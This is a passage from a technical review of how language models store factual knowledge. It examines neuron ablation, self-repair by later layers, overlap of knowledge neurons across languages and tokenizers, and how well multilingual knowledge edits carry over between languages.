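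The filter also complicates the comparison with other clustering methods. Chen and colleagues describe those methods as general-purpose algorithms applied directly to the distances between neurons, and say their own also takes function into account. They seem to have filtered only their own clusters, so part of their method's advantage might come from the filter rather than from better boundaries between components.

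They repeated the comparison on French queries with Llama 2, where their method averaged 11.38 and K-means 5.30, so the advantage is less likely to be peculiar to the English dataset. But they ran the search again in French, so the result doesn't show whether sets found with one query keep their pattern on another. The French comparison also uses the same ratio.

### Compensation by later layers

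Suppressing neurons changes the input to every later layer, and those layers may then restore the answer. Researchers call this self-repair. It can make a component look dispensable even when it contributes a great deal in the undamaged model.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and compared the layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the logit of the model's preferred word. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output and let later layers respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though damage to one layer might be expected to spread and make the total effect at least as large.

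Later layers compensated in two ways. In some examples, replacing the output of attention layer 18 caused layer 20 to contribute more. Several late feed-forward layers also normally lower the logit of the preferred word, and they lowered it less when the intervention had already reduced it. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Compensation on this scale could make an ordinary pair of neuron sets look degenerate. Suppose an answer leads by 6, and suppressing either set would reduce that lead by 10 if later layers did not respond. Suppressing one set would then lower the answer's probability from 0.998 to 0.018, so the sets would not look interchangeable. If later layers restored 70% of every loss, suppressing one set would reduce the lead by only 3, and suppressing both would reduce it by 6. The probability would fall from 0.998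 to 0.953 with one set suppressed and to 0.5 with both. These falls of 4.5% and 50% are similar to those that Chen and colleagues take as a sign of separate stores.

The interaction in this example is still zero, because the later layers restore the same share of each loss. Proportional compensation therefore looks like backup only when combined with the effect of the softmax. By contrast, a component that stayed inactive until the first set failed would produce a positive interaction, just as a second store would.

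In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied smaller parts of the model on more varied text. They replaced the output of individual attention heads, the parallel units in an attention layer, and measured self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

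Self-repair occurred in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between individual words. Sometimes the model overcorrected and did better without the attention head. Some of the repair came from small groups of feed-forward neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output. These neurons differed between prompts, so an experimenter who finds a "backup" with one prompt may not find it with another.

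Possibly 30% of the repair came from layer normalisation, a step that rescales the model's internal vector according to its size. Removing a component usually makes the vector smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. For a head whose output goes straight to the final normalisation, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

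where $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the removal and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct word's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.2 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.30 and the loss of the head subtracts 0.204, so the logit rises by about 0.1 even though the head was helping. Rescaling a vector supplies no information about Ireland or Dublin, so this part of the recovery can't come from a spare copy of the fact.

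### Compensation that was there all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair usually involves no new activity. In their account, some later neurons constantly oppose an earlier neuron. Removing the earlier neuron reduces their opposition, and the answer recovers part of its support.

They tested this by asking four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the difference in logits between the right and wrong verdicts. The researchers then varied the signal in these core neurons by degrees instead of simply deleting it. They wrote the contribution of a later neuron as

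$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the amount of signal that remains in the core. It is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the core no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when the core has the value it would have for the opposite statement. If $\gamma$ is negative, the later neuron opposes the core and becomes more helpful as the core's signal disappears.

A component that switched on only after damage should show a bend in this relationship, whereas one that always opposes the core should show a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the line at 1, 0 and −1 and checked the points halfway between. The line predicted them well, with an out-of-sample $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Of the 81 later components they tested, 52 reliably opposed the core and 16 reliably reinforced it.

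They chose the components for their connection with words such as "true" and "false", so the proportions don't describe neurons in general. Judging whether a statement is true also differs from recalling "Dublin", and the core neurons contributed to judgements about many subjects. The study does extend the evidence to individual feed-forward neurons, which the work on attention didn't suppress. They also disagree with Rushing and Nanda about normalisation, attributing at most 4.5% of the compensation to it in the cases they checked. The different model parts and tasks studied may explain the disagreement.

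It is unknown how much compensation contributes to Chen and colleagues' results, because none of these studies suppressed the same sets. Chen and colleagues suggest that compensation explains why suppressing some sets raises an answer's probability. However, the rises for their old pairs averaged under 1%, and suppressing a neuron that slightly opposed the answer would also raise the answer's probability.

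### Why zero is an awkward replacement

Zeroing a neuron removes everything it contributes, not just its contribution to the fact. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3.0 on the query about Ireland's capital and averages 2.5 on queries about other capitals. Zeroing it removes the full 3.0, although only 0.5 of that is specific to Ireland. Replacing 3.0 with 2.5 would leave the neuron's general role intact.

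Zero can also be a value that the neuron never takes in comparable sentences. Ahmad and colleagues place any replacement value $v$ on their scale with

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between a neuron's activations on a true statement and its false counterpart, and $\Delta$ is the second activation minus the first. If the activations are 3 and 1, then $m$ is 2 and $\Delta$ is −2, so zeroing the neuron gives $\lambda = -2$. This goes beyond removing the signal, and even beyond the value for the false statement. If the activations are 1 and 3, zeroing gives $\lambda = 2$, which strengthens the evidence for "true" when the experimenter meant to remove it.

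Zeroing also affects normalisation more. For one attention head in a small Pythia model, Rushing and Nanda checked the 2% of words for which the head had the largest direct effect. Zeroing the head caused normalisation to enlarge the remaining logits for all of these words. Substituting the head's average output did so for 98.75% of them, and substituting its output on unrelated text did so for 90.66%. Zeroing sometimes raised the correct word's logit even when the head had been supporting it. This might have contributed to the rises in probability that *Darkness Visible* found after zeroing knowledge neurons in GPT-2's last feed-forward layer.

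The alternatives have drawbacks too. An activation taken from the query about France might add support for "Paris", which would make the damage to "Dublin" look larger. McGrath and colleagues found that results from single replacements varied substantially, so they averaged over 15 source prompts. An average does not depend on one prompt, but it can be a value that the neuron rarely takes.

### A more decisive experiment

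A better test would be to locate the sets for each fact with some wordings of the query, then test those same sets using only new wordings that the intact model answers correctly. If the pattern came from the search, it should shrink or disappear. If it disappeared only for some wordings, that would instead favour query localization, the view that each wording has its own neurons.

The experimenter would then suppress every combination of sets, first replacing their activations with averages from queries about the same relation, then, in a second run, with activations from several individual queries. For each combination, the experimenter should report the change in log odds, the starting probability and whether the model's first choice changed. Three sets, $A$, $B$ and $C$, give seven combinations to suppress per wording. Reporting all seven would show whether each set is enough on its own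 for the model to recall the fact, which an average over partial suppressions can hide.

To test separately for compensation, the experimenter could suppress set $A$ again while holding the later components at their original outputs, as Rushing and Nanda did in their work on normalisation. Suppose suppressing $A$ normally lowers the answer's log odds by 0.5, but lowers them by 4 when the later components are held fixed. The later components must then have been making up most of the loss. Set $B$ might be among them if it lies in a later layer, so the experimenter would also need to release one group of components at a time to see which ones compensate.

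The other essential control is a comparison with random sets of neurons that match the proposed sets in size, layer and influence. Two sets match in influence if suppressing either one alone lowers the log odds by about the same amount. If the random sets interacted as strongly as the proposed ones, the boundaries found by clustering would have no special importance. The experimenter should apply the 0.3 filter to both kinds of set or to neither.

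The four explanations make different predictions on these tests:

| Explanation | Effects in log odds | New wordings | Matched random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stores that back each other up | Small loss until the last set goes | Pattern remains | Weaker pattern |
| Additive contributions | Each set costs about the same whenever it goes | Depends on the answer's confidence | Same pattern |
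| Compensation by later layers | Loss grows when the later layers are held in place | May vary between wordings | Similar pattern |
| Selection by the search | No consistent interaction | Pattern shrinks | Same pattern if put through the same search |

A strong interaction that survived all of this would show that the sets are interchangeable, but they could still be two ways of reaching one store. It would also not show whether the sets are degenerate or merely redundant, which depends on the other facts each set supports. Log odds would help here too, because suppressing each of two identical copies should produce closely correlated losses across several hundred other facts. Those facts should include some with the same relation, such as other capitals, because two sets that both promote city names would otherwise look like two sets that both store Ireland's capital.

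## Is the overlap between languages specific to the fact?

Suppose an experimenter lists 100 neurons that help a model answer "Dublin" in English and 100 that help it in French, and 30 neurons are on both lists. These 30 might store the link between Ireland and its capital, or they might respond to any question about Ireland, any question about capitals, or any sentence that is about to end in a name. Whichever is true, zeroing them would lower the probability of the right answer in both languages. Showing that the languages share the fact itself therefore requires a comparison with other facts.

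### Overlap by chance

If an experimenter draws $k$ neurons at random from a total of $N$, and then does so again, each neuron in the first draw has a chance of $k/N$ of being in the second. The expected number in both is

$$k \times \frac{k}{N} = \frac{k^2}{N}$$

Two random draws of 100 from 100,000 neurons would share 0.1 neurons on average. They would share none about 90% of the time, and two or more only about 0.5% of the time. By this standard, almost any overlap between languages is large.

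The standard is far too low, because attribution doesn't draw neurons at random. It favours certain layers, and within them it favours neurons that influence many answers. Both habits raise the expected overlap even if the two sets have nothing to do with the same fact:

| Neurons that attribution could plausibly select | Expected overlap of two sets of 100 |
|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 in two layers | 1 |
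| 1,000 that influence most answers | 10 |

The overlap is even larger if some neurons score highly on every query. If 30 neurons are always in the top 100, the English neurons for Ireland's capital and the French neurons for the inventor of the telephone will share at least 30. The baseline for judging an overlap of 45 for the same fact would then be at least 30, not 0.1.

Few of the studies that report shared neurons test whether the overlap between languages is greater for the same fact than for different facts. Chen et al. (2023) intersected the English and Chinese sets for each fact, and Zhang et al. counted neurons that were active across 34 relations at once. Xu et al. made the comparison for relations, and different relations had nearly two-thirds as much overlap as matching ones.

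### Neurons that recur whatever the question

*Darkness Visible*, the study of GPT-2 Small's last feed-forward layer, gives the clearest example of such recurring neurons. It identifies 27 neurons in that layer that seem to control how the model adjusts a prediction. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for a factual prompt were among these 27, compared with an average of 0.18 for 20 neurons chosen at random. The paper acknowledges that part of this excess is to be expected, because attribution selects influential neurons and the 27 are influential.

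Eight neurons each appeared in the top 20 for between 16 and 19 of the 20 prompts, though the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au", the symbol for gold. These counts imply that two prompts about different facts share, on average, between five and seven of their top 20 neurons from these eight alone, compared with 0.13 expected by chance.

Some of the eight neurons are active on most text. Neuron 2 is active on 88% of tokens, typically in the middle of a clause, and neuron 2600 is active on 79%, including dates, currencies and names. A neuron that responds to names could easily contribute to factual answers in general. In this layer, though, zeroing the selected neurons usually raised the probability of the correct answer, so they mostly suppressed it.

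The prompts were all in English, so the result doesn't show that the same neurons would recur in another language. Several of these neurons promote English words such as "the", which would be of little use in a Chinese answer. But the result does cast doubt on whether the neurons that Chen and colleagues found in both English and Chinese are specific to the fact, because most of those were also in the last one or two layers of their models.

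One remedy is to penalise recurring neurons before looking for overlap. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, did this with Llama 2 7B. (Lihu Chen's group at Imperial College London is separate from Yuheng Chen's team in Beijing.) They turned each question into a multiple-choice one, so that the model could give even a long answer as a single letter. They scored the neurons with an adapted version of Dai and colleagues' method, listed the high-scoring neurons for each query, and then adjusted the scores:

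$$\text{final score} = \text{attribution} \times \log\frac{n}{c+1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of queries and $c$ is the number of queries whose lists include the neuron. Search engines use a similar formula to give less weight to words that appear in many documents. With 600 queries, a neuron on 179 lists needs nearly four times the attribution of a neuron on five lists to get the same final score. The researchers also removed every neuron that appeared on more than 30% of the lists.

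To see what the removed neurons do, they looked at which words the neurons' output weights promote. Their examples included neurons for "in" and "and", for punctuation, for the names of months, and for the letters "B" and "C". The letter neurons appear because the questions were multiple-choice and every answer was a letter. All six examples were in the last two of the model's 32 layers.

The group then changed the remaining neurons' activations and divided the average change in the correct answer's probability by the change for unrelated queries. The results below are for 600 mLAMA questions in six languages.

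| Neurons changed | Ratio when doubled | Ratio when zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Dai and colleagues' method, adapted | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| New method, with common neurons left in | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| New method | 41.2 | 36.0 |

Excluding the common neurons made the effect of zeroing the rest about four times as selective. A minority of neurons that also matter for many other queries can therefore account for most of the set's apparent importance for a query.

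The neurons left over are less clearly specific to a fact. The unrelated queries came from other "fields", which for these questions probably means other languages. If so, a neuron that helped with every Japanese question would look highly selective. The 30% cutoff removes neurons that help with nearly everything, but it would keep this one because only 100 of the 600 questions were in Japanese. It would also keep a neuron that responded to every question about birthplaces in all six languages, because the questions covered five relations, such as place of birth and employer, and the neuron would appear on only about 20% of the lists.

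After filtering, the overlap between languages ranged from 0.02 for English and Japanese to 0.13 for French and Russian, compared with 0.35 to 0.49 between school subjects such as biology and geography, which were all tested in English. This seems to be evidence of separate neurons for each language. It doesn't show whether one particular fact relies on the same neurons in English and French, because the researchers pooled the neurons for all the queries in each language before comparing them.

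### The different-fact control

The tokenizer study by von Rad and colleagues addresses that question more directly because it measures sharing one fact at a time. Its 16 bilingual models were each trained on English and one other language (German, French, Arabic or Chinese), with equal numbers of tokens, 30 billion in total. Each model has 90,112 neurons (16 layers of 5,632), so two random sets of 100 neurons would share about 0.11 neurons on average.

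For each pair of languages, the researchers trained four models, each with a different tokenizer. The tokenizers had vocabularies of the same size, divided among 419, 20, five or two languages. The 419-language tokenizer has few entries for Arabic, so it splits most Arabic words into small pieces. The two-language tokenizer uses its whole vocabulary for English and Arabic.

The researchers tested each model on 461 to 697 facts from the PolyFact dataset that the model answered correctly in both languages. They measured damage as the fall in the correct answer's log probability, in nats. A fall of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

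Suppose the fact is Ireland's capital, the query is in French and the other language is English. The experimenter needs four measurements, each taken after zeroing a different set of 100 neurons. The figures here are invented:

| Neurons zeroed before the French query | Symbol | Damage in nats |
|---|---|---|
| English neurons for this fact | $d_{\text{cross}}$ | 5.0 |
| English neurons for a different fact | $b_{\text{cross}}$ | 4.0 |
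| French neurons for this fact | $d_{\text{own}}$ | 7.0 |
| French neurons for a different fact | $b_{\text{own}}$ | 4.5 |

The causal ablation transfer rate (CTR) compares what is left after subtracting the different-fact damage:

$$\mathrm{CTR} = \frac{d_{\text{cross}} - b_{\text{cross}}}{d_{\text{own}} - b_{\text{own}}} = \frac{5.0 - 4.0}{7.0 - 4.5} = 0.4$$

A rate of 0 would mean that the English neurons for this fact harm the French answer no more than the English neurons for some other fact. A rate of 1 would mean that, after the same correction, this fact's English neurons harm the French answer as much as its French neurons do. Without the correction, the example would give 5.0/7.0, or 0.71, which would make the languages look much more closely connected than they are.

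The correction was very large. Zeroing a different fact's neurons lowered the correct answer's log-probability by 3 to 7 nats, which divides its probability by 20 to 1,100. Zeroing 100 random neurons lowered the log-probability by at most 0.02 nats, or about 2% of the probability. Attribution evidently finds many neurons that the model relies on for factual questions of all kinds.

This weakens any claim of sharing based on a comparison with random neurons. Cao and colleagues found that their language-agnostic neurons affected answers more than a random set did, but neurons with a general role could account for the entire difference. The evidence is stronger for the experts that Bandarkar and colleagues located, because switching off another question's experts did little more harm than switching off random ones.

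Even after the correction, zeroing the neurons from one language consistently damaged the same fact in the other. Zeroing a language's own neurons usually did much more damage. Von Rad and colleagues conclude that the languages share only some of their neurons for a fact.

The choice of denominator may make the sharing look smaller than it is. A fact's French neurons are found with a French query, so they may be specific to its wording as well as its language. When Yuheng Chen's team erased GPT-2's neurons for one wording of a fact, the damage often did not carry over to other wordings in the same language. If French neurons found with one wording had a transfer rate of 0.5 on another French wording, a rate of 0.5 from English to French would mean the change of language made no difference. Von Rad and colleagues don't report transfer rates between wordings in the same language.

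### How the tokenizer changed the rate

The transfer rate generally rose as the tokenizer covered fewer languages. Between the 419-language tokenizer and the two-language tokenizers, it rose from 0.34 to 0.56 for French, from 0.10 to 0.33 for Arabic and from 0.51 to 0.61 for German. The rate for Chinese showed little systematic change. Von Rad and colleagues suggest this is because a fairly small set of characters covers most written Chinese, so extra vocabulary goes to character combinations, with diminishing returns.

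A higher rate doesn't always mean that zeroing the other language's neurons does more harm. For German, the damage from zeroing either language's neurons shrank as the tokenizer improved, but the damage from zeroing German's own neurons shrank faster. For example, if the corrected damage fell from 1.02 to 0.85 nats for the other language's neurons and from 2.0 to 1.4 nats for the language's own, the rate would rise from 0.51 to 0.61 even though the shared part mattered less in absolute terms.

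A simple count of shared neurons gave similar results. The researchers divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on either, then subtracted the overlap between different facts. With 100 neurons per list, this figure was higher with the five-language tokenizer than with the 419-language one by 0.025 for German, 0.031 for French and 0.047 for Arabic, but by only 0.001 for Chinese. When the overlap is small, an increase of 0.03 means about five more shared neurons out of 100. The increases for German, French and Arabic remained when the lists had 50, 200 or 500 neurons.

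Better tokenizers also produce better models, because each token covers more text. Sharing might therefore have increased because the models were more capable. Von Rad and colleagues fitted a regression to 80 checkpoints (copies of the models saved during training) and controlled for model quality. About half to two-thirds of the tokenizer's effect on the transfer rate remained. When they compared checkpoints whose accuracy on PolyFact differed by no more than one percentage point, the five-language tokenizer still had the higher rate for German (by 0.056), French (0.054) and Arabic (0.120), but not for Chinese.

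German and French consistently had higher rates than Arabic and Chinese. Similarly, Ifergan and colleagues found that edits carried over most between languages that use the same script. But German and French are also more closely related to English, and with two languages in each group, the tokenizer study can't separate the effects of script and relatedness. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* offers some evidence that relatedness matters. It scored how well each neuron's activity picks out a concept such as "house" in each language, and correlated those scores between languages. The scores were very similar for Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, which are related but use different scripts. Similar spelling might still raise the rates for German and French, because von Rad and colleagues excluded only answers with identical spelling, so pairs like "London" and "Londres" remained.

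### More sharing without more transfer

If two languages share more neurons for their facts, we might expect a model to benefit more from learning both. Von Rad and colleagues tested this by comparing each bilingual model with a monolingual one that had read the same amount of text in the language under test:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{L_{\text{mono}} - L_{\text{bi}}}{L_{\text{mono}}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's error in predicting new text, so a positive transfer means the second language helped. If the error is 1.00 for the monolingual model and 0.99 for the bilingual one, the transfer is 1%.

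The choice of tokenizer made almost no difference to transfer, whether from English or into it, and no tokenizer differed from the average by more than half a percentage point. Averaged over the four partner languages, transfer from English was slightly negative with every tokenizer, between −0.19% and −0.69%. Adding English helped French, left German about the same and made Arabic and Chinese worse. Transfer into English was more negative, between −2.29% and −3.08%.

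This counts against the idea that shared neurons bring a broad advantage, but it is only weak evidence about facts. The error covers all the words in ordinary web text, most of which depend on grammar and style rather than factual knowledge. A model could get much better at recalling English facts in Arabic with hardly any change in this measure. The researchers also compared the transfer scores when the models had read about 11 billion tokens in the language under test, whereas the sharing results come from the fully trained models.

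The study trained only one model for each combination of languages and tokenizer, so it can't show how much the rates depend on the random starting point. The pattern for German, French and Arabic makes it unlikely that the whole result is due to chance, but a difference between two particular models could be. All the models have about a billion parameters and were trained on at most 30 billion tokens, which is small by current standards. Each model pairs English with one other language, so the study can't show whether Arabic and French share neurons with each other, or what happens when dozens of languages compete for the same neurons. The test used only facts that a model answered in both languages, so the rates don't apply to facts it could recall in just one.

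### Concept, relation and form of the question

Subtracting the damage measured for a control fact removes whatever the two facts have in common, so the result depends on which control the experimenter picks. If the control for Ireland's capital is the inventor of the telephone, a neuron for Ireland and a neuron for capitals will both count as specific to the fact, even though each is involved in many other facts.

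*Qualifying Knowledge and Knowledge Sharing in Multilingual Models* (Guerin, Nefdt and Chemla, 2025) distinguishes three things a model has to master to complete "The capital of France is": the concepts involved (France and Paris), the relation between them (capital of) and the form of the prompt, including its language. A neuron with a high attribution score might contribute to any of these.

Guerin and colleagues applied Dai and colleagues' method to BERT, OPT, Llama and Gemma models, using parallel prompts and paraphrases in ten languages. They also tested "unnatural languages" such as AutoPrompt, in which an algorithm assembles a prompt from words that need not form a sentence. These prompts can elicit the same answer without ordinary grammar, which helps to separate a fact from the form of the question.

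They found several kinds of knowledge neurons. Some encode concepts at the level of entities, while others have a much less clear role and respond to several unrelated things. They also found overlap across up to all ten languages, which they take as a sign of a partly unified retrieval system that doesn't depend on language. That claim is about how the model finds an answer, and it could be true even if the model stored a separate link between France and Paris for each language.

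There is direct evidence that languages share neurons for relations. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* identified neurons for each relation using only English prompts, then switched them off while the model answered in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese. Accuracy on the relation fell in nearly all of these languages. The paper links this to other findings that models convert a question into something close to English in their middle layers. If so, a French question about Dublin would depend on the "English" neurons for capitals regardless of where the model stored the fact itself.

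The tokenizer study's control would not necessarily remove such neurons. An experimenter could do so by using three control facts for each target:

| English neurons zeroed before the French query about Ireland's capital | What they may share with the target | Damage in nats (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland's capital | Everything | 5.0 |
| Ireland's currency | The entity | 4.6 |
| Norway's capital | The relation | 4.3 |
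| The inventor of the telephone | Only general machinery | 4.0 |

Compared with the telephone question alone, the target's neurons do 1.0 nat of extra damage. But sharing the entity accounts for 0.6 of this (4.6 − 4.0) and sharing the relation for 0.3 (4.3 − 4.0). If these effects add up, only 0.1 nat is left for the link between Ireland and Dublin:

$$5.0 - 4.6 - 4.3 + 4.0 = 0.1$$

None of the studies above reports this calculation. Until someone does it with real measurements, a transfer rate such as 0.56 for French shows that two languages share neurons that matter more for one fact than for another. Those neurons may represent Ireland or capitals in general rather than the fact itself.

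## What do edits across languages show about where a fact is stored?

Suppressing neurons can show that a model depends on them, but not what they store. Editing is a stricter test because the experimenter writes a new answer into the model and then checks where else the answer changes.

### What each view predicts

Suppose an experimenter edits a model in English so that it gives Cork, not Dublin, as the capital of Ireland. The rival views predict different results:

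| How the model holds the fact | Other English wordings | French answer |
|---|---|---|
| In one small set of neurons | Cork | Cork |
| In several interchangeable sets | Cork if the edit outweighs the unedited sets, otherwise Dublin | Same as in English, if the languages share the sets |
| In a separate copy for each language | Cork | Dublin |
| In one shared store, reached through each language's name for Ireland | Cork | Cork if the edit changes the store, Dublin if it changes only the route from the English name |
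| As associations between particular words | Cork only in similar wordings | Dublin |

Most of these views allow the French answer to stay the same, so that result alone does little to distinguish them. If the sets are interchangeable, editing one and then suppressing it should make the model go back to "Dublin", because the other sets still hold the old answer. If there is only one set, suppressing it after the edit should leave the model with neither answer.

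Editing the fact in both English and French is a further test. If each language has its own copy, both copies would need to be changed, and neither edit should affect the other. If the languages share one copy, the English edit should make the French edit largely unnecessary.

### Editing the neurons that languages share

Zhang and colleagues built an editing method on the neurons they had found to be active in both English and Chinese. After selecting the neurons that are often active on a fact in every language being edited, they search for a set of numbers to add to those neurons' activations at the last token of the subject's name. The same numbers have to work in every language, so the search minimises

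$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{KM}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log P(y_k \mid p_{k,m}, x_k) + 0.0625\,D$$

Here $x_k$ is the question in language $k$, $y_k$ is the new answer in that language, and $p_{k,m}$ is one of $M = 4$ random prefixes added to the question. $D$ measures how much the edit changes the model's predictions after a neutral phrase such as "Ireland is a". Including it protects other facts about the subject.

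The method never changes the model's weights. It caches the numbers with the subject's name in each language and adds the numbers whenever a query contains one of those names.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with several baselines. MEMIT spreads a rank-one edit like ROME's over several layers, and PMET is a refinement of MEMIT. LoRA trains small matrices that it adds to the model's weights. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the new answer to the edited question, in percent, after edits in 12 languages at once:

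| Language | Shared neurons | LoRA | MEMIT | PMET | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.1 | 99.2 | 74.4 | 80.5 | 48.2 |
| German | 96.8 | 98.4 | 71.1 | 73.2 | 35.1 |
| French | 97.6 | 97.2 | 67.4 | 66.6 | 31.9 |
| Turkish | 97.2 | 98.8 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 29.6 |
| Russian | 94.1 | 98.3 | 84.1 | 75.2 | 15.8 |
| Chinese | 81.8 | 81.3 | 63.5 | 61.6 | 25.7 |
| Thai | 88.3 | 96.2 | 82.9 | 74.8 | 13.7 |
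| Average of all 12 | 94.5 | 96.3 | 69.8 | 69.4 | 29.0 |

The new method clearly beat the other methods that edit chosen locations, but not LoRA, which makes no attempt to find a fact's neurons. On reworded questions the two were level, at 87.4% and 87.2%. The new method's higher overall score comes from unrelated questions, where it kept almost 100% of the original answers and LoRA kept 3.3%. The cache guarantees this result, because the model runs unaltered when the query doesn't contain an edited name. (LoRA's scores for unrelated questions and for reasoning from the new fact are identical in all 12 languages, so one set is probably a copying error.)

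The choice of neurons also made little difference. When Zhang and colleagues edited English and Chinese together in Llama, using random neurons from the same layers instead of the shared ones lowered the average score only from 74.9 to 74.7. The shared neurons made up about two-thirds of each edited layer, so a random set of the same size would contain many of them. But in BLOOMZ, a version of the multilingual model BLOOM trained to follow instructions, the shared neurons made up only a quarter of each layer, and random neurons still scored 77.7, compared with 77.9 for the shared ones. A much smaller selection, 1.9% of each layer, scored 77.4 in BLOOMZ. Comparing that selection with equally few random neurons would better test whether the shared neurons matter, but Zhang and colleagues compared only the larger sets with random neurons.

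These edits also used the new answer in every language. In an early experiment with Llama 2 7B, Zhang and colleagues edited in one language only, and the English edits carried over poorly to Chinese even though the method was designed around shared neurons. The average over their four measures was 80.0 in English and 37.3 in Chinese. One of the four is the share of unrelated answers that stay the same. If that was again 100%, the other three averaged about 73 in English and 16 in Chinese.

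### Separate changes for shared and language-specific neurons

*MEMLA* (2024) describes a method that does change weights. The method locates a fact's knowledge neurons in each language, using the attribution method from the 2023 degeneracy paper. It treats the neurons common to all languages as language-independent and the rest as language-specific. It then trains a LoRA matrix for each group, with a mask that confines the changes to that group's weights.

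They tested the method on mGPT in 12 languages and counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Edits made in English succeeded for 99.9% of facts in English, 86.1% in French, 67.6% in Chinese and 61.8% in Thai. The average over the 11 other languages was 74.4%, compared with 70.5% for MEMIT. For edits made in Chinese, the average was 65.5%, compared with 58.5% for MEMIT.

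The lower figures may reflect very little transfer. A model with no preference between two answers will favour the new one about half the time by chance. Another baseline, MEND, succeeded in only 35.3% of cases in English, the language of its edits, yet scored 55.1% in Thai, not far below *MEMLA*'s 61.8%.

The researchers also tried leaving out the changes to each group of neurons. With both groups changed, edits made in Chinese succeeded in other languages 65.5% of the time. The rate fell to 61.2% without the changes to the language-independent neurons and to 60.9% without the changes to the Chinese-specific ones. If the language-independent neurons held the fact for every language and the Chinese-specific ones held only a Chinese version, leaving out the language-independent ones should have lowered the rate much more. The two groups may differ in size, which complicates the comparison,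 but the result doesn't suggest that the language-independent neurons have a special role in transfer.

### Edits that barely overlap

Most datasets for multilingual editing are translations of English ones, so they contain few subjects that matter mainly to speakers of other languages. For *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) started with Chinese instead. They used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to draft questions on subjects such as Chinese literature and history, along with English versions, and reviewed the results by hand. The dataset has 1,010 facts, each with a true answer and a false one to write into the model being edited.

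They edited about 1,000 facts at a time in four models. The table shows success rates for Llama 3 8B, in percent:

| Method and language of the edits | English answers | Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, Chinese | 19.6 | 63.2 |
| MEMIT, English | 75.5 | 44.4 |
| MEMIT, both | 72.7 | 63.2 |
| PMET, Chinese | 19.5 | 41.8 |
| PMET, English | 19.6 | 43.2 |
| PMET, both | 19.9 | 43.2 |

MEMIT's edits appear to have hardly carried over between English and Chinese in either direction. PMET's scores were nearly the same whichever language the researchers edited, so its edits apparently did almost nothing, and its scores of about 20% in English and 42% in Chinese are probably close to what the unedited model would score. MEMIT's 44.4% in Chinese after English edits is only slightly above that baseline. An unedited model can score well above zero because success counts matching tokens, so an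 answer can earn partial credit if it shares characters with the new one.

Hu and colleagues then compared the weight changes at layer 12. They flattened each change into a vector and measured the cosine between the English and Chinese vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine was only 0.027 to 0.042. When they edited both languages together, the change was almost the sum of the two separate changes, with a cosine above 0.976 between the joint change and that sum. They conclude that models store knowledge for the two languages in disjoint subspaces.

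The cosine can't support that conclusion alone. In a single edit of this kind, the change to one layer is an output vector $u$ multiplied by a vector $a$ that depends on the subject's key. For two such changes,

$$\cos(\Delta_1, \Delta_2) = \cos(u_1, u_2) \times \cos(a_1, a_2)$$

If the outputs had a cosine of 0.6 and the key vectors 0.05, the cosine between the edits would be 0.03, within the range that Hu and colleagues found. The edits would then write similar content, and their low cosine would come almost entirely from the model responding differently to the name in English and Chinese. When the keys differ this much, the editing formula also makes the combined change close to the sum of the separate changes, so the additivity isn't independent evidence of separate storage.

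The neurons most affected by the edits also overlapped more than the word "disjoint" suggests. For 1,000 edits, Hu and colleagues report that just under 32% of the neurons on at least one list were on both, so nearly half of each list was also on the other. But the lists combine many facts, so the overlap may come from neurons that matter for editing in general.

Zhang and colleagues found more interference between languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, editing English and Chinese together lowered MEMIT's average score by 9.6 points in English and 5.6 in Chinese, compared with editing each alone. This doesn't show that the two languages share a store either, because two changes to the same weights can interfere regardless of what those weights stored before.

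### What blocks an edit from carrying over

In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of keys and outputs separately. They edited Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B in English and tested the edits in German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. Besides ROME and MEMIT, they used AlphaEdit, which restricts each change to directions that other stored knowledge barely uses.

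Let $r_1$ be the change in a layer's output that the edit makes at the English name, and $r_2$ the change that an edit made directly in Hindi would make at the Hindi name. With ROME, the English edit produces $\alpha r_1$ at the Hindi name, where

$$\alpha = \frac{k_1^T C^{-1} k_2}{k_1^T C^{-1} k_1}$$

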